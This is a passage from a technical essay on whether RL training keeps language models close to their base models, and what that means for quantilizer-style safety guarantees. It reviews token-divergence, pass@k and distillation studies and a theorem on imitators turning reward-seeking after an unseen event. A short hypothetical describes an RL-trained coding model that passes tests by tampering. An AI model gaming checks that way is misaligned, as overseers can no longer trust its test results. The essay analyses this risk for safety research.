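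The bounds multiply again each time the reference policy is reset. If each of k rounds keeps every density ratio below M relative to the policy that round started from, the final policy's density ratios relative to the original policy are only guaranteed to stay below M^k.

Whether the ratios come near that limit depends on the reward. If every round uses the same reward and reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β). The k rounds are then equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/k, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.01. With a fixed pass/fail test, the ratios stay below 1/p because more rounds only bring the policy closer to the filtered model. In the earlier example with p = 1%, a second round at β = 0.2 raises the ratio from 60 to 99.6 rather than squaring it to 3,600.

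The product becomes dangerous when the reward changes between rounds, for instance when developers add tests or retrain the reward model. If three successive tests each accept 1% of what the current policy writes, a reply that passes all three can become a million times more likely than it was at the start.

Measuring KL divergence from one reset to the next can understate this growth. Suppose the first round raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The KL divergence for that round is only about 0.02 nats, because the reply is still rare. After a reset, the second round raises the probability from one in a thousand to one half, which adds about 2.8 nats. The two rounds total less than 3 nats, but the final model's KL divergence from the base model is about 13.1 nats, and the density ratio for the harmful reply is 500 billion.

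## How far do RLHF and reasoning RL move a model from its base model?

We can only learn how far training has moved a model by measuring it. In the reasoning models measured so far, most next-token probabilities barely differ from the base model's. But over a long answer, the ratios at the few tokens that do differ can multiply into a density ratio far above any useful limit. Whether this breaks the quantilizer guarantee depends on whether the guarantee covers exact texts or the plans they express.

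### Early measurements of RLHF

The first studies of RLHF measured distance over complete replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that, as an early Anthropic assistant was trained, its reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The exponential formula predicts this square-root relationship if rewards for the starting model's replies are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best policy at a given KL divergence then gains σ·√(2·KL), so a gain of two standard deviations takes 2 nats and a gain of four takes 8.

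Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. The best-of-n runs went up to about 60,000 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 10 nats.

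Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models write answers and checked how the corresponding base models ranked each token. At most positions, the chat model had chosen the base model's top-ranked token. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as connecting phrases and safety disclaimers. Later researchers applied the same kind of comparison to reasoning RL. Their results come mainly from mathematics with a pass/fail reward, so they do not directly measure how far RLHF moves a current chat model.

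### Most token choices hardly change

The most detailed measurements come from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter base model. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains training more tightly. The test problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

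Each reasoning model wrote 32 answers per problem. At every position in these answers, the researchers gave the base model and the reasoning model the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

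The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Yet accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from about 8% for the base model to 26% under SimpleRL and 45% under DAPO. The same sparse pattern appeared in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, on a set of science questions, and in a Qwen3-8B model with longer training. On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, where the model settles on an approach, and grew slightly again near the end.

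In a smaller Qwen model, a stricter limit on how far each update could raise a token's probability meant that fewer positions changed, but those that changed most diverged more. During DAPO training of the same model, the top 5% and top 1% of divergences also grew faster than the rest. A ceiling on the density ratio depends on these extremes, so the share of unchanged positions is a poor guide to whether the ceiling holds.

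### Swapping a few tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the changed positions caused the higher accuracy. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, but the reasoning model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the other, the reasoning model wrote the answer and the base model supplied those tokens. The counts below exclude cases where both models picked the same token. All results are for the 2024 problems.

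| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, swapping 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single decision accounts for the gain. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, even though replacing them led the reasoning model to wrong answers.

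In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO. They built a hybrid that samples from the base model unless the two models' top-ranked tokens differ, in which case it takes the GRPO model's top-ranked token. These cases made up about 4% of tokens, and the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain from GRPO (95% interval 77% to 109%).

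The hybrid always began its answers with "Alright", as the reasoning model usually does. Forcing only this first word on the base model raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. Using the same opening and then the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the hybrid and 19.3% for the reasoning model. So most of the gain after the first word came from using the reasoning model's choice of tokens, not just from sampling less randomly at those points. A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas lowered accuracy to 4.5%, although the reasoning model writes that word often.

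Small edits had large effects because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the reasoning model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The base model wrote about 96% of the hybrid's tokens, but it was continuing from openings and turns that it often would not have produced itself.

### Supervised fine-tuning moves the model further

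Further training does not always produce such sparse changes. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 worked answers distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuning changed many more positions than DAPO did, and at those positions it more often promoted tokens to which the base model gave low probability.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy by RL on mathematics problems with known answers. They fine-tuned other copies on a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems, either with or without its long reasoning. The KL divergences below measure how far the RL copy and the copy fine-tuned without the long reasoning moved from the base model.

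| Test set | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.019 | 0.283 |

RL on mathematics changed the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions much less than fine-tuning did. In the RL model's reply to a request for a resignation email, 14 tokens had changed rank relative to the base model. A fine-tuned model's reply had 158 such tokens, including "Wait" and "Hmm", as if the model were working through a mathematics problem.

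In both comparisons, fine-tuning pulled the models towards text written by a different model, so the distance depends partly on how much that teacher differed from the base model. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers would instead pull it towards the filtered model, which can be much closer to the base model. The difference between RL and fine-tuning still matters for finished products, where a small change from RL is usually added to a possibly larger one from fine-tuning.

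### Small changes add up over an answer

The logarithm of a text's density ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Meng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' complete texts is likewise the sum of the expected divergences at each position, where the first model writes the preceding text. Suppose a model writes 10,000-token answers and diverges from its base model at 2% of positions, by 0.5 nats each. Those 200 positions add up to 100 nats, although the average per token is 0.01. Since KL divergence is the average log-ratio, some answer must be at least e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely under the model as under its base model.

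A true quantilizer would also change few tokens noticeably, but its total change would be far smaller. The filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on success, is an exact quantilizer. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that conditioning on success multiplies each token's probability by the chance of success after writing the token, divided by the chance just before. If an unfinished answer has a 20% chance of ending correctly and a certain next token would raise that to 30%, the token becomes 1.5 times as likely.

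Most tokens barely affect the chance of success, so their probabilities barely change. Kim and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence between the original model and the conditioned one is D at some position, the choice of token there shifts the chance of success by at most √(2D) on average. For a divergence of 0.0002 nats, the average shift is at most two percentage points.

The factors along a correct answer multiply to exactly 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate, because the intermediate chances of success cancel. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the log-ratios of any correct answer add up to 2.3 nats, regardless of its length. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the total is 9.2 nats. The log-ratios in the example above total 100 nats, so that model cannot be a filtered model on any such problem, even though 98% of its token choices are unchanged.

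The figures from Huan and colleagues suggest that real totals can be this large. If the RL model's own answers average 0.084 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer totals 84 nats. The filtered model's total would be about 0.5 nats on a problem that the base model solves 60% of the time.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a lower bound that needs no such assumption. They examined 38 correct answers written by the hybrid, on 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The reasoning model's choices replaced about 239 tokens per answer, or 4% of the total. At each of these points the base model's first choice was a different token, so it gave the chosen token a probability of at most one half, while the hybrid picked that token with certainty. Wherever the two models' first choices agreed, the hybrid sampled exactly as the base model does. An answer with 239 replacements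 is therefore at least 2^239, or about 10^72, times as likely under the hybrid as under the base model. The reasoning model's own ratio may be lower, because it samples at those points instead of always taking its first choice.

### What the token measurements can miss

Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a poor measure of the largest density ratios. If the reasoning model gives a token probability 1, the divergence is about 0.689 nats when the base model gave that token one chance in a thousand and 0.693 when it gave it one in a trillion, although the density ratio is a billion times larger in the second case. A large ratio can also occur when the divergence is small. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, as the reckless plan's did in the first example, and the other tokens keep their proportions, the divergence is only about 0.0035 nats, well below the 0.01 that Meng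 and colleagues count as low.

Their main analysis would usually miss such a token, because at each position they kept only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the probability, before comparing the distributions. This was reasonable because the models wrote their answers under the same restriction, so the comparison reflects what they could actually write. But it does not cover a system that samples more widely. The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and found the same sparse pattern, which supports their account of the typical position. However, the repeated analysis does not measure the largest ratio, and the answers still came from restricted sampling, so they contained few of the unlikely continuations where a large ratio would matter most.

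### Ordinary plans in unusual wording

These ratios may exaggerate the danger. Suppose a base model chooses equally between "so" and "therefore" at 239 points in an answer, and training makes it always write "so". The resulting text has the same ratio of 2^239, but it doesn't contain a new plan. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined looked similarly minor. About 75% were paraphrases and other changes of ordinary words, 12% changed the formatting of mathematics, and only 2% changed a number.

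Meng and colleagues conclude that RL steers the model towards lines of reasoning already available to the base model. Where the reasoning model clearly diverged from the base model, its top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. At these positions, the base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens and almost none of SimpleRL's. Zhang and colleagues add that the base model's uncertainty predicts well where the two models will differ most. RL therefore seems to change predictions mostly where the base model was uncertain, although DAPO also changed some of its confident predictions.

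However, as with the six-move scheme to crash a market, plausible choices can add up to an implausible plan. If an approach requires 20 choices that the base model would each make 30% of the time, the base model takes that approach about 3.5 times in 100 billion attempts. If only two of the choices determine the approach and the other 18 are wording, the base model takes it 9% of the time. Each token has the same rank in both cases, so token measurements cannot distinguish them. The swapping experiments do not settle this either, because tokens that looked interchangeable still affected whether the answer was correct. A reader therefore cannot safely dismiss a change as wording by looking at it. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish that RL creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

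### Choosing the level of the guarantee

A ceiling on the density ratio can apply to the wording of a text, to the plan it carries out, or to the outcome. The ratio for a plan is the average of the ratios for all the texts that express it, weighted by their probability under the base model. A ceiling on wording therefore also limits plans and outcomes, but a ceiling on outcomes does not limit wording. When the cost function depends only on the plan, the quantilizer proof also works with plans in place of texts, and a shift in wording from "therefore" to "so" doesn't affect the plan's ratio.

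Two texts with the same plan may cause different amounts of harm. Suppose training makes no plan more than M times as likely as under the base model, and raises the average harm within each plan by at most a factor of K. Expected harm is then at most M·K times the base model's. For example, a coding assistant might become five times as likely to reset passwords by emailing a link. If 1% of the base model's programs for doing this contain a security flaw, and training raises that share to 20%, flawed programs become 100 times as common, while a guarantee based only on the plan's probability would allow for a factor of five.

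So a guarantee should be stated for plans, described in enough detail that texts with the same description do about the same harm. For advice to a person, a summary of the recommended actions may be enough. For code or commands that a machine will run, the description may have to include individual tokens, because one character can change which files a command deletes. Someone also has to sort texts into plans, and a sorting error can put a harmful text under the same plan as a harmless one.

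Outcomes are easier to compare when someone can name them in advance. A developer worried about market crashes can estimate how often each model's plans cause one, without deciding whether two plans are alike. But this covers only the harms the developer lists, and quantilizers were attractive because their designers did not need to list them. Estimating how often a rare outcome occurs also requires very large samples from the base model, just as it does from people.

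These experiments measured only one outcome in detail, whether an answer is correct. By that measure, the models moved much less than their wording suggests. On the AIME problems, correct answers became 1.9 times as common in Zhang and colleagues' model and 5.4 times as common under DAPO. These are averages over problems, so the ratio could be very large on a problem that the base model almost never solves.

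## Does reasoning RL produce answers that the base model would almost never give?

The base model also finds a correct answer to most of the mathematics problems tested if it gets a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. RL-trained models solve some puzzles that the base model doesn't solve in that many attempts, and training in stages can make a model routinely solve problems it used to solve once in many thousands of attempts. These tests nearly always check only the final answer, so we can't use them to put an upper bound on how unusual the reasoning behind it has become.

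### What repeated attempts reveal

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. When s is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts include at least one success 63% of the time. So if a base model solves a problem within k attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/k or higher. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, RL probably can't have made success on that problem much more than k times as common.

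For a single problem this estimate is rough. At 95% confidence, one success in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as low as one in 20,000, and no successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with any rate up to about 0.3%. Luck can also make two equally good models look different. If both solve a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each gets 1,024 attempts, there is a nearly 50% chance that exactly one of them solves it, so the number of problems a model gains means little without the number it loses.

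Researchers mostly use pass@k to test whether RL teaches a model anything new, so they count a problem as already within the base model's reach even if it is solved only once in a thousand attempts. But the quantilizer guarantee is weak at that success rate, because even the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on success, may have up to a thousand times the base model's expected hidden cost.

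### The case that RL only sharpens the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on mathematics. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva mathematics set than its RL counterpart.

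Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would probably find the right one within a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the RL model for 23. On AIME, the base model had one for five out of six problems, and the RL model for four out of six. The same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

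Yue and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that every line of reasoning in the RL models already exists in the base model. On two AIME problems, they measured how predictable the RL model's answers were under the base model, averaged per token. The answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones. But small differences per token can add up to a very large density ratio over a whole answer.

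The same experiments show that RL falls well short of the filtered model, which would solve on the first attempt every problem the base model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues trained models with six RL algorithms and tested them on new problems from the training source. Each model's score with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked individual questions over many more attempts, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They mainly studied ProRL, the NVIDIA recipe that periodically resets its fixed reference model. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model answered 28% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 4% for the model it started from. After 1,024 attempts, the starting model had reached 40%, while the ProRL model had reached only 30% because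 its answers had become so consistent.

Overall, these losses outnumbered the gains. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model missed, but failed on 175 that its starting model solved. On many tasks, though, the two models reached the same score when given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL scored 96% on the first attempt and the starting model scored 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

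A September 2026 interpretability study by Du, Tang and colleagues, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also supports this. They identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model had failed on these problems when it always took its most likely token, but with ordinary sampling it solved them 23.5% of the time, and it solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each. Even perfect accuracy after RL would make success on them only about four times as common.

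Du and colleagues also found that much of the early gain in another small model came from how it presented its answers. They identified features that RL had strengthened, mostly ones tied to formatting, and added them to the model from before RL. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. So a low pass@k can mean that a model rarely puts its answers in the format the checker accepts, and a large rise in measured success need not involve any new reasoning. After 2,000 more training steps, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

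### Where RL reaches further

ProRL claims the opposite in its title, that prolonged RL expands the boundaries of reasoning. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, ProRL argues that base models overtake RL models only in areas that pretraining covered well, and that RL can add much more elsewhere. Four of ProRL's eight authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the disagreement is partly within one group.

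Wu and colleagues' results partly support ProRL's position. Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three puzzles (completing one-dimensional patterns, planning how to move boxes, and colouring graphs with 20 vertices), the first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. But ProRL started from a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and none of these counts measures distance from a model of human text.

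Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark from problems that base models fail. They filtered a pool of 53,682 problems, confirmed the answers with stronger commercial models, and gave each of 21 open models 1,024 attempts at what remained. The resulting 181 problems cover ordinary school topics and have a median difficulty for people of 4 out of 10. They then tested each trained model on the problems that its own starting model had never solved.

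| Trained model | Training | Problems the starting model never solved | Share solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | RL | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL, first version, 1.5B | RL | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | RL | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | RL | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation from a stronger model | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from a stronger model | 116 | 66% |

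The smaller figures may partly reflect luck. If a starting model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of missing it in a run of 1,024 attempts. It then has a 63% chance of solving that problem in a second run of the same length. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a fresh run of the starting model to score close to zero, but a gain of 5% or 10% is hard to interpret without that run. Skywork's 21% is harder to attribute to luck. Its training kept the model's choices more varied, which may have helped it find unfamiliar solutions.

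Distillation, meaning fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, clearly went further, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the models' training also differed in other ways. Yue and colleagues saw the same contrast in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which beat its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues kept the starting model and the set of problems the same. On Minerva with 256 attempts, the base model solved 63% of the problems, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 67%, and the RL method DAPO lowered it to 55%. Distillation can train a model on solutions it would never have sampled, so the base model's success rate doesn't limit which answers distillation can make likely. Many reasoning models go through both distillation and RL.

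### Why the base model catches up

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why base models overtake RL models. In this theory, a model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses across all problems. RL multiplies the probability of each strategy by an exponential of its average success rate, much as the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each reply. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one strategy lowers that of others. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in average first-attempt accuracy makes at least one problem harder for the model to solve.

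Suppose 90% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 10% only with geometry, and the right method always works. The base model tries algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40%. After RL, it tries algebra 99.9% of the time.

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% |

In this example, the problems that the model becomes less likely to solve are also the hardest ones for the base model. Liu needs a condition of that kind to prove that the base model must eventually overtake the RL-trained model. The loss also depends on the strategies being truly exclusive. In one of Liu's counterexamples, three strategies are each the best on a different problem, but the third also solves the other two problems 96% of the time. Moving probability to the third strategy from a 60:40 mixture of the other two makes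 no problem less likely to be solved. There would also be no loss if the model could choose its strategy separately for each problem.

Liu's conclusion that RL can't widen the frontier of reasoning goes beyond what the theorem supports. The theory assumes that training changes how often a model tries each strategy, but not how well it carries one out. But a network that gets better at algebra by practising it can gain accuracy without giving anything up. Liu makes no claim about any particular language model beyond what published curves show.

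A fall in pass@k mostly doesn't matter for the quantilizer guarantee, because the guarantee allows a policy to drop options. In the example, geometry becomes 400 times rarer, while algebra becomes only 1.7 times as common.

Methods that try to recover the lost variety can loosen that limit. Under the usual KL penalty, if one correct reply starts out a million times rarer than another, it stays a million times rarer. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) change this by multiplying each text's probability in the reference distribution, which the penalty pulls the model towards, by a guide function. One version of the function favours passages where the model is unsure how to continue. They report higher scores on three sets of mathematics problems, both with one attempt per problem and with 256.

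The density ratios then also depend on the guide function. If p is the base model's success rate and the guide function varies by up to a factor of 50 among the correct replies, the maximum density ratio relative to the original reference rises from 1/p to as much as 50/p. A developer who keeps the penalty but changes its target has to include that factor when bounding the ratios.

### Learning an improbable chain one step at a time

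RL can reward only the answers that a model samples during training. If a solution takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole solution right with probability p^n. When n is large, ordinary RL almost never has a success to reward.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, avoid this by first showing the model a known solution with only its last step missing, so an attempt succeeds with probability p. Once the model does well, they hide one more step. The model has already learned to complete the later steps, so only the newly hidden one is hard. For an n-step solution, this replaces a single search with success probability p^n with n searches that each succeed with probability about p.

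The experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a chain of 16 binary calculations, each depending on the one before. A model that follows the format but guesses each result would get the whole chain right about once in 65,536 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning followed by standard RL taught the model only the format, but with the staged method it learned the task in under 700 training iterations.

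Each stage here at most doubles the probability of a correct step, as a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would. A developer who checked only the latest stage would see a ratio of two, but over 16 stages success becomes about 65,000 times as common. The same compounding occurs when developers reset the reference model between rounds with different rewards.

The method needs worked solutions that it can reveal to the model, so the model learns partly from whoever wrote them. It also didn't help instruction-tuned models, or models whose pretraining had already covered most of the problem types. But ordering problems from easy to hard might have a similar effect without revealing any solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that such ordering can take a model beyond its base.

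RL can teach a model to combine familiar skills in new ways. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that apply several changes in sequence to a string of text. The models learned the individual operations from supervised examples, then learned through RL to recombine them in arrangements they had not seen, including chains of four operations after training on chains of three. RL worked best when the supervised examples covered every operation and the RL tasks required new combinations of them.

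In their theory, selecting successful attempts boosts a step with probability p in proportion to p(1 − p) and to how much the step improves the chance of success. A step that the model never takes gets no boost. So RL may not invent new steps, but the six-move scheme to crash a market didn't need any, because each of its moves was fairly common.

### Agents and longer training

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and a few with 32 billion. The models were trained on mathematics, code and puzzles with answers that a program can check, and the runs other than ProRL were mostly short. Results could be very different on tasks with many steps, because small gains at each step compound. If RL raises an agent's accuracy from 80% to 99% on each of 50 decisions that must all be correct, the agent succeeds about 42,000 times as often.

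Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for such an effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs up to five times. They trained it with RL on 200 questions, then gave it and its instruction-tuned starting model 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the RL model solved five that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. The gap between the models widened with more attempts, whereas in the mathematics studies it had closed.

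Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extends what agents can do, but six changed questions are too few to establish this. If gains and losses were equally likely, RL would do at least this well about 11% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the same model gained three and lost three. There is better evidence that RL and supervised fine-tuning differ. On the 100 test questions, the RL model solved nine that a model fine-tuned on the same 200 training questions missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the RL model missed. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from RL mainly to better use of the retrieved text, with the model choosing more often among strategies it already had.

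*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that RL has largely failed to take models beyond the limits of their base models, because rewards are sparse and the number of possible actions is enormous. Neither work tests agents that operate for hours. There seems to be no published pass@k comparison for the long agentic training behind the leading models of 2026, and outsiders can't easily make one because the developers rarely release the base versions.

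### A familiar answer by an unfamiliar route

Even a perfect pass@k result would limit only how much the overall success rate has increased. In the earlier coding example, the base model passes the tests 1% of the time, nearly always honestly, so the problem counts as solvable by the base model. If RL produces a model that always passes by tampering, success becomes only 100 times as common, but tampering becomes a million times as common. The test results alone would show only the 100-fold increase in success.

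The mathematics studies also don't establish whether the base model and the RL model reach their answers by the same method. Yue and colleagues checked that the base model's reasoning was valid, but valid reasoning could still differ from the RL model's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may accept a final answer without examining the steps before it. Du and colleagues show that the base model can solve their 29 problems, but not that it solves them the way the RL model does.

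To close the gap, researchers would have to sort the RL model's correct answers by method, then sample the base model to see how often it uses each one. A few hundred samples per problem would be enough for common methods, but confirming that a method is extremely rare would take millions, as it would for a rare disaster in human behaviour. Computing the base model's probability for one of the RL model's answers takes far less compute, but it gives the probability of that exact wording rather than of the method.

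## Does staying close to the base model mean staying close to people?

A policy can stay close to its base model and still do things that people almost never do. Pretraining penalises a base model heavily for giving too little probability to what people write, but only lightly for giving a little probability to what they would never write. Optimisation can then shift the policy toward those overrated possibilities. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalises this concern as a theorem, tests part of it on a language model, and proposes a remedy. In the paper, the "trusted policy" is the behaviour that a base model imitates. The people behind it need only be trusted to avoid the particular disasters the designer is worried about.

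### The direction of KL divergence

Next-token training minimises the average of −ln M, where M is the probability the model gave to what came next. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) splits this loss into the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which training cannot change, and KL(people‖model). This divergence averages over what people do, but safety depends on what the policy does, so safety requires a limit on KL(policy‖people) or, for a quantilizer, on the largest ratio of the policy's density to people's.

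Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can be infinitely far from people in KL divergence even if both are very close to the base model. They use a two-outcome case like this one. Suppose people never choose the reckless plan, and the base model gives it a probability of 1%. KL(people‖model) is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the base model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes chooses the reckless plan.

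Training penalizes the opposite mistake more heavily. If people choose a plan 1% of the time and the model gives it a one-in-a-million chance, KL(people‖model) is about 0.08 nats, eight times as much. An uncertain model therefore does better to give some probability to acts it has never seen. Laplace's rule is a simple way to do this. It assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an act that has not occurred in n decisions. After a million decisions without a crash, the estimated risk is about one in a million, even if the true risk is one in a trillion.

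The training loss does not show how far a model remains from the demonstrator, because nobody knows the entropy of the demonstrator's choices. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* points out that the difference between two models' losses on the same data does show which is closer to the demonstrator.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, show that a guarantee of closeness depends on strong assumptions about the demonstrator. The standard results require the demonstrator to belong to a limited, known class of policies. If only the rule for what counts as correct comes from such a class, and the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way, no learner can be sure of matching the demonstrator's distribution. Joshi and colleagues don't need that match because they want one good answer per question, but a quantilizer's guarantee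 does need it, at least for harmful acts.

### What overrating does to a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues write about KL penalties and mention quantilization only as a closely related approach, but the problem carries over. Let H(a) be the probability that people take action a, and M(a) the probability under the base model. A quantilizer over the base model keeps Q(a) at or below M(a)/q. If the base model overrates harmful actions by at most a factor of λ, so that M(a) ≤ λ·H(a), then

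Q(a) ≤ λ·H(a)/q.

The ceiling relative to people is therefore λ/q instead of 1/q. There is no ceiling if the model gives any probability to a harmful action that people never take. Giving a harmful action less probability than people do only makes the quantilizer safer.

In the trading example, people crash the market once in a million decisions, and q is 0.01.

| Crash probability under the base model | KL(people‖model), in nats | Most that the quantilizer can crash the market |
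|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000007 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 100% |

In the last row, the model is still only 0.01 nats from people, yet the bound allows a crash every time.

If KL(people‖model) is limited to a small ε nats, the model can still do something people never do with probability about ε. The same is true of GRPO's penalty, which in effect measures divergence in the same direction. For this limit alone to keep a 0.01-quantilizer's rate of harm below one in 10,000, ε would have to be below a millionth of a nat for the whole reply, or a billionth of a nat per token for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

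When a situation comes up often, data can correct the model. The harder case is a situation that has never come up before.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for reward-seeking

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It uses every program that could have produced the data so far. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more, and programs gain weight when they predict the data well. The method's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. When the data are human actions, the result is a very careful imitator of people.

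Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the stock market opening on a Sunday. For every program that predicts what traders do, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts the actions of a policy that scores close to the maximum on the stated goal U. The second program is Δ bits longer because it also has to describe E, U and a target score, and include code that searches for a policy that beats the target.

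Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first program. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so past data has not changed this ratio. Across all the pairs, programs that predict near-maximal pursuit of U once E happens hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

A policy that switches to this behaviour after E makes no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ·ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats for each bit of Δ. This bound covers all the agent's actions after E, however many there are.

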